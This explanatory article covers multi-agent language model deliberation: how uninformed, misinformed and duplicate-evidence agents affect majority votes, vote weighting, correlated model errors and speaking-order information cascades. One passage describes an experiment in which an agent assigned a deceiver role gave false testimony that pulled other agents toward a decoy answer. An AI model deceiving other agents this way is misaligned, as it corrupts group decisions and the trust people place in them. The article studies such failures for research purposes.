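# Uninformed agents in multi-agent language model deliberation

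## What an uninformed agent is and how groups of language models decide

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. If that text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. A language model agent is a model combined with the instructions, documents and tools that a designer supplies for a particular job. Two agents may therefore run on the same model and differ only in the text they have been given. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how groups of agents lose facts during discussion, defines an agent by its underlying model, the part of the evidence it receives and its starting position.

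In multi-agent deliberation, several agents work on one question. They exchange answers and reasons over one or more rounds, and a rule then combines their answers into a group answer. Designers hope that the agents will catch one another's mistakes and pool the information each one holds. The method goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which several copies of a model solved a problem separately, read each other's solutions and answered again. Most later authors also call this method "debate", but the word has an older use as well. In cooperative deliberation, the agents are all asked to find the right answer, and the group's own rule settles the outcome. In oversight debate, which came first according to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), AI debaters argue opposing sides before a judge who is less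 capable or less informed than they are.

An uninformed agent is one that answers a question despite having no evidence beyond what every other agent has. Many deliberating groups include such agents. They can outvote the only agent that has looked at the relevant document, but they can also do no harm, and in some tasks they help.

For example, a company must choose between two suppliers, A and B, and asks five agents which is better. Initially, each supplier is equally likely to be the better choice. One agent has read an audit report on both suppliers and picks the better one 90% of the time. The other four have no relevant information, so they guess, and each is right half the time. All votes count equally, and a supplier needs three to be chosen.

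### One deliberation, step by step

Each agent first answers privately, so that its answer reflects only its own evidence. The program that runs the group then copies every answer, usually with the reasoning behind it, into the other agents' prompts. Each agent then revises its answer or keeps it. Exchange and revision may repeat for several rounds before an aggregation rule produces the group's answer. In the supplier case, the four guessers first see the audit findings during the exchange, if the agent with the report included them in its response. That agent also sees the four guesses, which it may mistake for opinions based on evidence.

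In one problem from Du and colleagues' paper, an agent revises its answer twice after reading another agent's solution. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent set up the equation wrongly and answered 225, while the other correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. One exchange later, it answered 595. Its last message repeats the other agent's figures without any new calculation, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell whether it had found its mistake or only deferred to the other agent.

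One choice in designing such a group is its size. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds to save money, and saw further gains with more of both. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three, five and seven agents for up to five rounds on tasks ranging from medical questions to coding. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Turns with little content, such as repetition, abstention or blank output, appeared in 14.7% of the failed debates with seven agents and 4.4% of those with fewer.

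The designer also decides which agents see which others' messages, how much of the earlier discussion agents can read, and in what order they speak. *The Deliberative Illusion* represents the first choice as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second receives the first one's messages in each round. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert that judged whether a given text supports a claim. On one dataset, hiding the earlier rounds from the agents lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.8%. Ji also ran the panel in all six possible speaking orders. The best and worst orders differed by 1.6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict that its role favoured.

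Even the wording of the request to revise affects the debate. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

The aggregation rule may be a majority vote, a requirement of consensus, or a judge who reads the discussion and picks an answer. Consensus needs a fallback for groups that never agree. In Pitre and colleagues' standard set-up, a model checked whether all answers were equivalent, and a moderator chose if the agents had not agreed by the last round. The details of a rule can matter as much as its type. Ji's panel gave the skeptic a veto but checked for a majority first, so the skeptic could never overturn two other agents who agreed.

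### Informed, uninformed and misinformed agents

An informed agent holds evidence that bears on the right answer and that others lack. Confidence is not a reliable way to identify such agents, as an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent alone can only give a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, whichever type it saw. Together they can determine with certainty whether they match.

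Chu and Shen's notation allows a sharper definition. Let Y be the right answer, S the information that all agents share, Uᵢ the private evidence of agent i, and U₋ᵢ the private evidence of everyone else. Agent i is informed if

I(Y; Uᵢ | S, U₋ᵢ) > 0.

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much Uᵢ reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has everything else in the group. It equals one bit, the whole answer, for each connector agent, although either agent's evidence alone gives no information about Y. It is zero for the four guessers in the supplier example. If exactly two agents hold the same report, it is also zero for both, because each adds nothing once the other is present. Such a pair is best treated as one informed agent and one duplicate.

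A misinformed agent has received false evidence, such as a forged audit report, and reports it in good faith. An agent that guesses between two suppliers is right half the time, while one that trusts a good forgery may be wrong nearly every time and can give specific reasons for its answer. An agent may also lie. In the experiments of *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one agent in the group had the role of a deceiver, and its false testimony both drew other members to the decoy answer and left more of them uncertain. The remedies differ because checking sources may expose a forgery or a lie, but a guess has no source to check.

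Agents can be uninformed in three ways. The simplest is lack of access, where the agent never received the document. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several texts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, the largest effect of any design choice they tested.

An agent may also have the evidence but not enough ability to use it. The formula above does not capture this, because it measures what an ideal reader could extract. Chu and Shen sent a complete table of 1,024 coded entries to a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, and asked for one entry. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with a reasoning allowance of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and all 25 with 32,768. Ability in this sense depends on both the model and its reasoning allowance. Even when such an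 agent's vote has no value, its message may still be useful, since an agent that cannot interpret a balance sheet can quote the decisive line to one that can.

Finally, an agent's evidence may merely duplicate what others have. If all five agents had read the same audit report, each would be right about 90% of the time, but all five would count as uninformed because none would have evidence that the others lacked. Ji's panel was such a group. Its three agents all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and received the same claim and the same text. Ji writes that such agents "cannot add a missing source", though they can point out details that the others overlooked and average out random slips. Their second-round arguments were mostly very close in meaning to what the group had written in round one, but Ji measured closeness with an automatic text comparison, which could miss a small but decisive correction.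 Ji also found, without relying on that comparison, that 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong however the agents' instructions were reworded.

Duplicate evidence is less of a handicap when the hard part of a task is the reasoning. Du and colleagues used copies of one model, all of which saw the whole problem. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69.0%, and the deliberating group 81.8%. In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. The model was an early ChatGPT, and current models can do this arithmetic without help. But the mechanism, in which one agent checks another's working, does not require private evidence.

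### Why agents without evidence answer anyway

An agent that is guessing could abstain, but it often votes because the designer has told it to answer. When Pitre and colleagues gave agents a question and no documents, their prompt included the line "If unsure, still choose the best short answer span." In groups with assigned roles, agents without access to the documents had instructions to rely on their role and the debate history, so from the second round on, any evidence they used came from the other agents.

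Leaving some agents without the documents can be a sensible division of labour. On HotpotQA, three-agent groups answered 39% of questions correctly from the question alone, 71% when they had roles and some agents lacked the documents, and 74% when they had tools for consulting evidence. With about a hundred questions per setting, the last two figures are practically equal. On the harder MuSiQue, the figures were 18%, 39% and 53%, so the groups with roles did worse than those with tools.

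Training, like the prompts, encourages models to answer when they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally able model that admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost one point, a coin-flip between two suppliers would also earn zero on average. Developers optimise for the tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one member of their team, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

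More capable models still have this problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Sometimes a model's reasoning identified the missing information, but the model still gave a definite answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, cites earlier findings that the failure persists across model sizes and families, and that extra training in reasoning makes it worse.

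The habit of guessing is not universal, though. In 46.3% of Pitre and colleagues' debates, at least one agent returned "unknown" at some point, although over a third of those responses were blank. Some developers also now train models not to guess. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, used "I don't know" as the label for questions without a reliable answer and kept only sample responses that were fully correct or abstained. Whether an agent without evidence will offer an answer should therefore be tested for the particular model and prompt.

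### Independent noise and shared bias

The effect of the guesses depends on whether the agents guess independently. Suppose each of the four uninformed agents tosses a fair coin. In six of the sixteen equally likely outcomes, the votes split two against two, and the agent with the report decides alone. In eight they split three to one, and in two all four agree. With more guessers, the proportion of votes on each side gets closer to half, so independent noise cancels, although in a group of five it often doesn't cancel completely.

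Now suppose that all four favour whichever supplier the question lists first, and that the company lists the suppliers in random order. Each agent is still right half the time, but the four votes always fall on the same side, and when they are wrong they outweigh the report. Adding guessers with the same leaning only adds more votes to that side.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two cases. If two agents have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

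P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated error. For two guessers with error rates of one half, the sum is (1 + ρ)/4. They are both wrong a quarter of the time if they guess independently and half the time if a shared bias makes them always err together, and neither agent's record alone is enough to tell these cases apart.

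There is good evidence that language models guess with a bias. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin fifty times each, with explicit reasoning switched off. In English, GPT 5.1 chose heads 84% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose tails. Several copies of one such model would make a poor set of independent guessers. The biases differed between models, so a mixed group might offset some of them.

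The biases that directly affect the supplier choice are less varied. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models recommend one of two closely matched products and found that they chose the first-listed one too often. They also warn that if a tester balances the order, this bias averages out to a 50% rate that looks like indifference. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model tested favoured the first proposal it received, which won in 60% to 100% of cases, while the third almost never won. Order bias is easy to deal with, because shuffling the options separately for each agent turns the shared bias into something close to independent noise. Shuffling does not remove a preference for a familiar company name.

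Using different models reduces this problem less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models, reading their verdicts on factual claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models had some knowledge of the claims they judged. Agents that know nothing about either supplier can rely only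 on their leanings, and their guesses could be more strongly correlated than these figures suggest.

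## Calculating what uninformed votes cost

A designer can calculate the accuracy of a vote before running the group if they know how often each agent is right and whether the agents tend to be wrong together. The calculation covers votes cast before any discussion, since discussion makes agents less independent.

### The jury theorem and the supplier vote

The usual mathematical argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of voters choose between two options, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then right with probability

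P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches certainty. At p = 0.6, a majority of 5 voters is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and if it is exactly one half, size makes no difference.

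The theorem requires that each agent be right more than half the time and that agents' errors be independent. An agent that tosses a coin fails the first condition, and agents whose guesses lean toward the same answer fail both.

In the supplier example, the informed agent is right 90% of the time. If it is right, the group needs at least two correct guesses from the four coin-flippers, which it gets in 11 of 16 cases. If the informed agent is wrong, the group needs at least three, which it gets in 5 of 16. So the majority is right with probability

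0.9 × 11/16 + 0.1 × 5/16 = 0.65.

The company would do much better to ask only the informed agent. When the number of guessers, m, is even, the informed agent decides the vote only if the guesses are tied, which happens with probability t = C(m, m/2)/2ᵐ. Otherwise the majority of guessers decides it and is right half the time. The group's accuracy is therefore ½ + (p − ½)t, where p is the informed agent's accuracy.

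| Group | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| One agent at 0.9 | 90% |
| The same agent and two coin-flippers | 70% |
| The same agent and four coin-flippers | 65% |
| The same agent and ten coin-flippers | 60% |
| The same agent and four agents sharing one guess that is right 40% of the time | 40% |
| Three agents at 0.8 | 89.6% |
| The same three and two coin-flippers | 82.4% |

Four agents that share a guess always outvote the informed agent, so the group is exactly as accurate as the guess.

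Two guessers reduce the accuracy of three informed agents less, because their votes matter only when the informed agents split two to one. If each informed agent is right with probability 0.8, the three split in favor of the right answer with probability 0.384 and in favor of the wrong one with probability 0.096. Two guessers voting by coin flip overturn such a split a quarter of the time, which lowers the group's accuracy by 0.096 and raises it by 0.024, a net loss of 0.072.

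By the same reasoning, if an odd-sized group has members who are all right with probability p, adding two independent newcomers with accuracy q lowers the group's accuracy unless q/(1 − q) is at least √(p/(1 − p)). The newcomers' accuracy must be at least two thirds when p is 0.8, and at least three quarters when p is 0.9. Two agents that are right 60% of the time would satisfy the jury theorem's condition but still make either group less accurate.

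A larger group votes more accurately if the number of informed agents grows along with the number of guessers. A majority vote of five agents with 90% accuracy and twenty guessers with 50% accuracy is right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for one informed agent and four guessers, because independent guesses cancel out better in larger numbers. Even so, the five informed agents alone would be right 99% of the time.

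Uninformed votes lower accuracy further when there are more options. Suppose the company were choosing among four suppliers, with the most votes winning and ties broken at random. Adding four agents that guess evenly among the suppliers to the 90% agent would lower the group's accuracy to 46%.

### Why a voter who knows nothing should abstain

In the 1994 Illinois election, 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. These voters were already at the polls, so the effort of getting there cannot explain the difference. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) offered another explanation in *The Swing Voter's Curse*: a voter who knows little can do better by leaving the decision to people who know more, even if voting takes no effort.

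Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument rests on the fact that a vote matters only when it changes the result. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone wants the alternative if the cost is low and the status quo if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest know only that it is high with probability 0.9. Suppose the uninformed voters all choose the status quo because the cost is probably high. If it is high, the informed voters choose the status quo too, and no single vote can change the result. An uninformed vote can therefore be decisive only if the informed voters have chosen the alternative, which means that the cost is low and the status quo is the wrong choice.

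The uninformed voters shouldn't all switch to the alternative either, since each would then want to switch back. Abstaining solves the problem. If all but one of them abstain, the remaining one can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by voting against that person. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for either option strictly prefers to abstain.

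In the supplier example, suppose three of the guessers abstain and the fourth votes, with a coin toss to settle ties. The guess changes nothing when it agrees with the informed agent's vote. When the two disagree, a coin toss replaces a choice that is right 90% of the time. The group's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the same as when two guessers vote.

The argument for abstaining assumes that the voters want the same outcome and that some of the others may be informed. If nobody else is likely to know anything, a voter with a slight reason to prefer one option should use it. An agent's decision to abstain must also depend on its lack of knowledge, not on the answer it favours. Meir and Ghalme (2025) point out in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* that the jury theorem assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote does not depend on the voter's preference.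 If agents abstained more readily when they leaned towards supplier B, the tally would be biased towards A.

### A laboratory test with people

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) tested the theory on 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. In each round, the computer showed one of two jars with the colours of its balls hidden. Jar 1 held six white balls and two red ones, and jar 2 held six white and two yellow. Each student privately uncovered one ball. A red or yellow ball identified the jar, while a white one gave no information about it, so each student had a one in four chance of being informed. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, without discussion. Every member of the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

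In some rounds, the computer added two or four votes for jar 1, regardless of which jar was the true one, to stand in for partisans. The experimenters also varied the odds that jar 1 was the true one. The table shows the choices of students who drew a white ball.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted vote for jar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
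| 1/2 | 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 73% | 7% | 0% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 63% | 30% | 33% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 38% | 58% | 73% |

All 422 informed votes went to the right jar. Without partisans, most uninformed students abstained, as the theory predicts, but a fifth of them voted for jar 1 when it was slightly more likely, though the theory predicts that none would. Simple guessing cannot explain the rounds with partisans, in which many students voted for the jar that was no more likely, or even less likely, to be the right one.

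Later experiments only partly support the theory. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* reports that most of the theory's predictions held in larger groups, but that group performance fell further than predicted as the partisan imbalance grew. In Großer and Seebauer (2016), *The curse of uninformed voting*, people could choose whether to obtain information, and uninformed voting was common even when they could abstain. Allowing abstention also had a drawback, because fewer people obtained information than when voting was compulsory. Similarly, an agent that decides whether to search for documents might search less if it can abstain.

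### When uninformed members help

The rounds with four computer votes show how an uninformed vote can be useful. Suppose both jars are equally likely. If every uninformed student abstained, the group would be right 52% of the time, because the informed students would need to outnumber the four partisans whenever jar 2 was the true one, and on average fewer than two of the seven students were informed. If every uninformed student voted for jar 2 instead, their votes would offset the partisans' votes, and the group would be right 78% of the time.

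This worked because the students knew that the partisans existed and which way they would vote. An agent in a deliberating group seldom knows that another member will back supplier A regardless of the evidence. If the designer does know this, removing that member's vote is simpler than recruiting others to cancel it.

*Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin et al., 2011) describes a mechanism that needs no such knowledge. In its computer models of groups that must stay together but disagree about which way to go, a minority with strong preferences could lead the whole group, because its members gave way less than the majority did. Adding individuals with no preference returned control to the majority. The added individuals followed their neighbours, responding to how many were going each way rather than how determined they were, and so reinforced the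 larger side. An experiment with golden shiners, a schooling fish, showed the same effect. The researchers trained a majority of the fish to swim to one coloured target and a minority to swim to another, which the species naturally prefers. The groups tended to choose the minority's target until the researchers added untrained fish.

The effect occurs only if the uninformed members follow others instead of guessing and the majority's preference is not too weak. The minority's power must also come from persistence. In a single vote with equal weights, a minority loses however strongly it feels, so the uninformed members have no excess minority influence to correct. In the models, very large numbers of uninformed individuals eventually made the choice noisier.

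The fish also had no right answer to find. Couzin and colleagues measured whether the group followed the majority's preference, which improves accuracy only if the majority is right. Uninformed agents could protect a group in which three agents have sound evidence and one misinformed agent refuses to yield. In the supplier example, the informed agent is in the minority, so agents that follow the most common answer would help outvote it.

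### Weighting votes instead of excluding them

Excluding agents treats competence as all or nothing. A more flexible rule gives each vote a weight. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, Bayes' rule determines the best weights. A vote for supplier A from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count

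w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of the agent's competence. The group picks the side with the larger total.

An agent with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, one at 0.8 gets 1.39 and one at 0.6 gets 0.41. Six agents at 0.6 must all vote the same way to outweigh one at 0.9. A coin-flipper gets zero, so in the supplier example the rule gives the same result as exclusion, and the group is right 90% of the time. An agent at 0.4 gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other option.

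Weighting has an advantage over exclusion when the weaker agents know something. If one agent is right 80% of the time and four are each right 65% of the time, excluding the weaker four gives 80% accuracy, an equal vote 81.1%, and a weighted vote 82.4%. In the weighted vote, the weaker agents overrule the stronger one only when all four disagree with it.

The weights need not be exact. If the designer wrongly believed that each of the four coin-flippers in the supplier group was right 65% of the time, the group would still be right 85% of the time. A harder problem is that the formula depends on each agent's accuracy on the question at hand. Even an agent with an excellent average record should get no weight on a question if it lacks the relevant document.

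The agents could supply weights themselves, each dividing one vote among the options according to how likely each option seems. An honest guesser would divide its vote evenly and have no effect. Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011), in *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, show why this can help when there are many options. In their model, each voter sees one of two possible signals about which of n options is correct. Let ε be the smallest difference between any two options in the probability of a given signal, and η the acceptable risk of error. If each voter can name only one option, the group may need a number of voters proportional to n³ε⁻² log(1/η). If voters can divide their votes, the factor n³ disappears. This reduction depends on the agents accurately reporting how unsure they are.

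### How many votes correlated models are worth

All these calculations with separate guesses assume independent errors, but language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from giving weaker models equal votes.

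Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts such correlations into an effective number of votes. For k voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ,

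n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This equals k when there is no correlation and 1 when the correlation is perfect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated it for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, adding more models could never bring the total above 2.6.

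To measure the loss in accuracy, Kohli simulated independent judges that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates as the real ones, allowing for the difficulty of each item. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the items were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

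Weighting each model by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time, so their weights could not differ much. Kohli's result is good evidence that weighting cannot remove correlation, but it is little guide to a group that mixes one well-informed agent with several guessers, where weighting can help far more.

The effective number of votes measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how much power they have. Four agents that share one guess provide at most one vote's worth of evidence, but they still cast four votes. The log-odds rule also counts the same evidence several times when correlated agents are right more often than not. A designer who knows that two agents will nearly always agree should give the pair roughly the weight of one.

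Even the error rate of each agent and the correlation between each pair are not enough to predict how often a majority vote is right. Suppose that three agents are each wrong half the time and that no two of them have correlated errors. If the number of wrong agents is always zero or two, with every possible set of wrong agents equally likely, the majority is right 25% of the time. If the number is always one or three, again with every set equally likely, the majority is right 75% of the time.

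Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models in a group are wrong on a fraction β of questions, no vote among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Pairwise correlations do not determine β. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the ratio is uncertain. The limit applies to the answers the group votes on, so discussion can raise it if an agent produces a correct answer that nobody gave at first, as happened in some of Du and colleagues' arithmetic groups.

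The safest estimate therefore comes from recorded answers. The designer gives each agent the documents it would have in the real group, collects its private answers to questions with known solutions, and applies the voting rule to those answers. This method accounts for every form of correlation without needing a formula. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 questions.

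If the correct answers aren't available, contradictions can still reveal some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. How often this happens is a lower limit on how often the two models accept the same false claim. In the supplier case, the designer could ask each agent separately whether A is better and whether B is better. The test misses agents that are wrong but consistent, so four agents that always prefer the first-listed name could pass it if the names stayed in the same order.

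## Checking whether speaking order starts an information cascade

In the votes calculated so far, no agent saw the others' answers before giving its own. Many designers instead let agents speak in turn, each reading the earlier answers first. The speaking order can then determine the outcome, even if every agent reasons correctly from what it knows.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels their own tip for B, so they also choose A, based on its 51% chance. They would have chosen A whatever their tip was, so the third person learns nothing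 from their choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. In an information cascade like this one, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information.

### How two matching answers settle the rest

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often a cascade ends on the wrong option. Their model fits a variant of the supplier choice in which eleven agents choose between suppliers A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each agent has read a different customer's review, and each review has a two-in-three chance of favouring the better supplier. The agents speak one after another and hear which supplier each earlier speaker chose, but not what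 that speaker's review said. An agent that finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first agent follows its review. The second can infer that review from the first agent's choice. If its own review agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two reviews cancel out and it chooses at random.

Suppose that the first two agents both chose A, and the third has a review that favours B. The probability of two choices of A is 5/9 if A is better and 2/9 if B is, so the odds are 5 to 2 that A is better. The third agent's own review halves those odds, to 5 to 4. A is still more likely to be better, so the third agent chooses A whichever option its review favours. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third, as is every later agent. If the first two agents disagree, however, their choices cancel and the third is in the same position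 as the first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the theory, states the rule that once one option is ahead by two, every later agent chooses it.

For reviews that are right with probability p, the first two agents both choose correctly with probability p(1 + p)/2 and disagree with probability p(1 − p). Since a disagreement restarts the process, the probability c that the cascade ends up on the right option satisfies

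c = p(1 + p)/2 + p(1 − p)c.

With p = 2/3, this is c = 5/9 + (2/9)c, so c = 5/7, or 71%. A majority vote of the same eleven agents, each following its own review, would be right 88% of the time. A majority of just three private votes would be right 74% of the time, which is still better than the cascade. Adding agents to the queue hardly helps, because the chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is about 1 in 1,800.

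The coin tosses cause some of the loss. If agents always followed their own review when the evidence was balanced, the cascade would be right 80% of the time, because the second agent's choice would always reveal its review.

Once a cascade has begun, agreement among all eleven agents is no stronger evidence than agreement between the first two. The odds in favour of A remain 5 to 2, while eleven independent reviews that all favoured A would give odds of 2,048 to 1. Someone who sees only the final tally can't tell these cases apart.

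Because so little evidence supports a cascade, a little new evidence can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one agent's private evidence can be enough. A better-informed agent can also break away. For example, an agent with the audit report from the earlier example would go against a cascade, since the report is right 90% of the time and so gives odds of 9 to 1. If that agent spoke first, everyone else would follow it and their reviews would never affect the outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the best-informed members to speak last. This helps only if the other agents can still respond, because in a group that votes once, a last speaker who dissents is outvoted ten to one.

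The model assumes that agents see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If every agent quoted its review, even when choosing against it, later agents could count the reviews, and enough contrary ones would change the group's choice. Language model agents usually give reasons, which should make them less prone to cascades than the model predicts. But an agent that goes along with the others may repeat their reasons and leave out its own evidence.

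### When the first speaker has no evidence

Now the first speaker is uninformed. It has read no review and picks a supplier at random, but the others believe it has evidence as good as theirs. The table lists the possible cases for the first two speakers.

| First choice | Second agent's review | Chance if the first speaker is informed | Chance if it guesses | What the second agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
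| Right | Right | 4/9 | 1/3 | Agrees |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | 1/6 | Tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | 1/3 | Tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | 1/6 | Agrees |

If the first speaker guesses, the first two choices are both right with probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 and both wrong with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. They disagree the remaining quarter of the time, and the third agent then starts afresh with a 5/7 chance of a correct outcome. In total, the group is right with probability

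5/12 + (1/4)(5/7) = 25/42,

or 60%. One guess has cost a group of eleven more than 11 percentage points, although the other ten agents all have evidence and reason correctly from what they believe.

The same guess does much less harm later on. If the uninformed agent speaks second, the group is right 69% of the time, and if it speaks tenth, its guess makes almost no difference. If it speaks first but the others know that it is guessing, the guess does no harm, because they can ignore it and the group is again right 71% of the time.

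Banerjee's own model includes uninformed agents and many more options, of which only one is right. A first speaker without evidence does no damage there, because it picks an option that everyone recognises as meaning "no signal". The trouble comes from uninformed agents that speak later. They copy an earlier choice, and others may take the copy for independent support. Let α be the share of agents with evidence and β the probability that such evidence is right. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the group, is

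(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

If β, the chance that an agent's evidence is correct, is two thirds and 90% of agents have evidence, the chance that no one chooses the right option is about 5%. If only half have evidence, it is 20%. If everyone chose privately, someone in a large enough group would be almost certain to find the right option. Banerjee concludes that a group can benefit from hiding earlier choices from the first few agents, even though each of them would prefer to see those choices.

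Agents can also protect themselves if they know that some speakers may have no evidence. In the model of *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020), rational agents discount a choice that a fake agent might have made, and they discount it more as fake agents become more common. To do the same, language models in a group would need a reliable way to estimate how often the others guess.

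### Cascades among people and language models

*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) credits Anderson and Holt (1997) with the first experiment to document information cascades in people. It also cites a later analysis of many such experiments, which found that people rely on their own evidence more often than would be best for them. Those who speak later benefit, because each choice then reveals more about the speaker's evidence.

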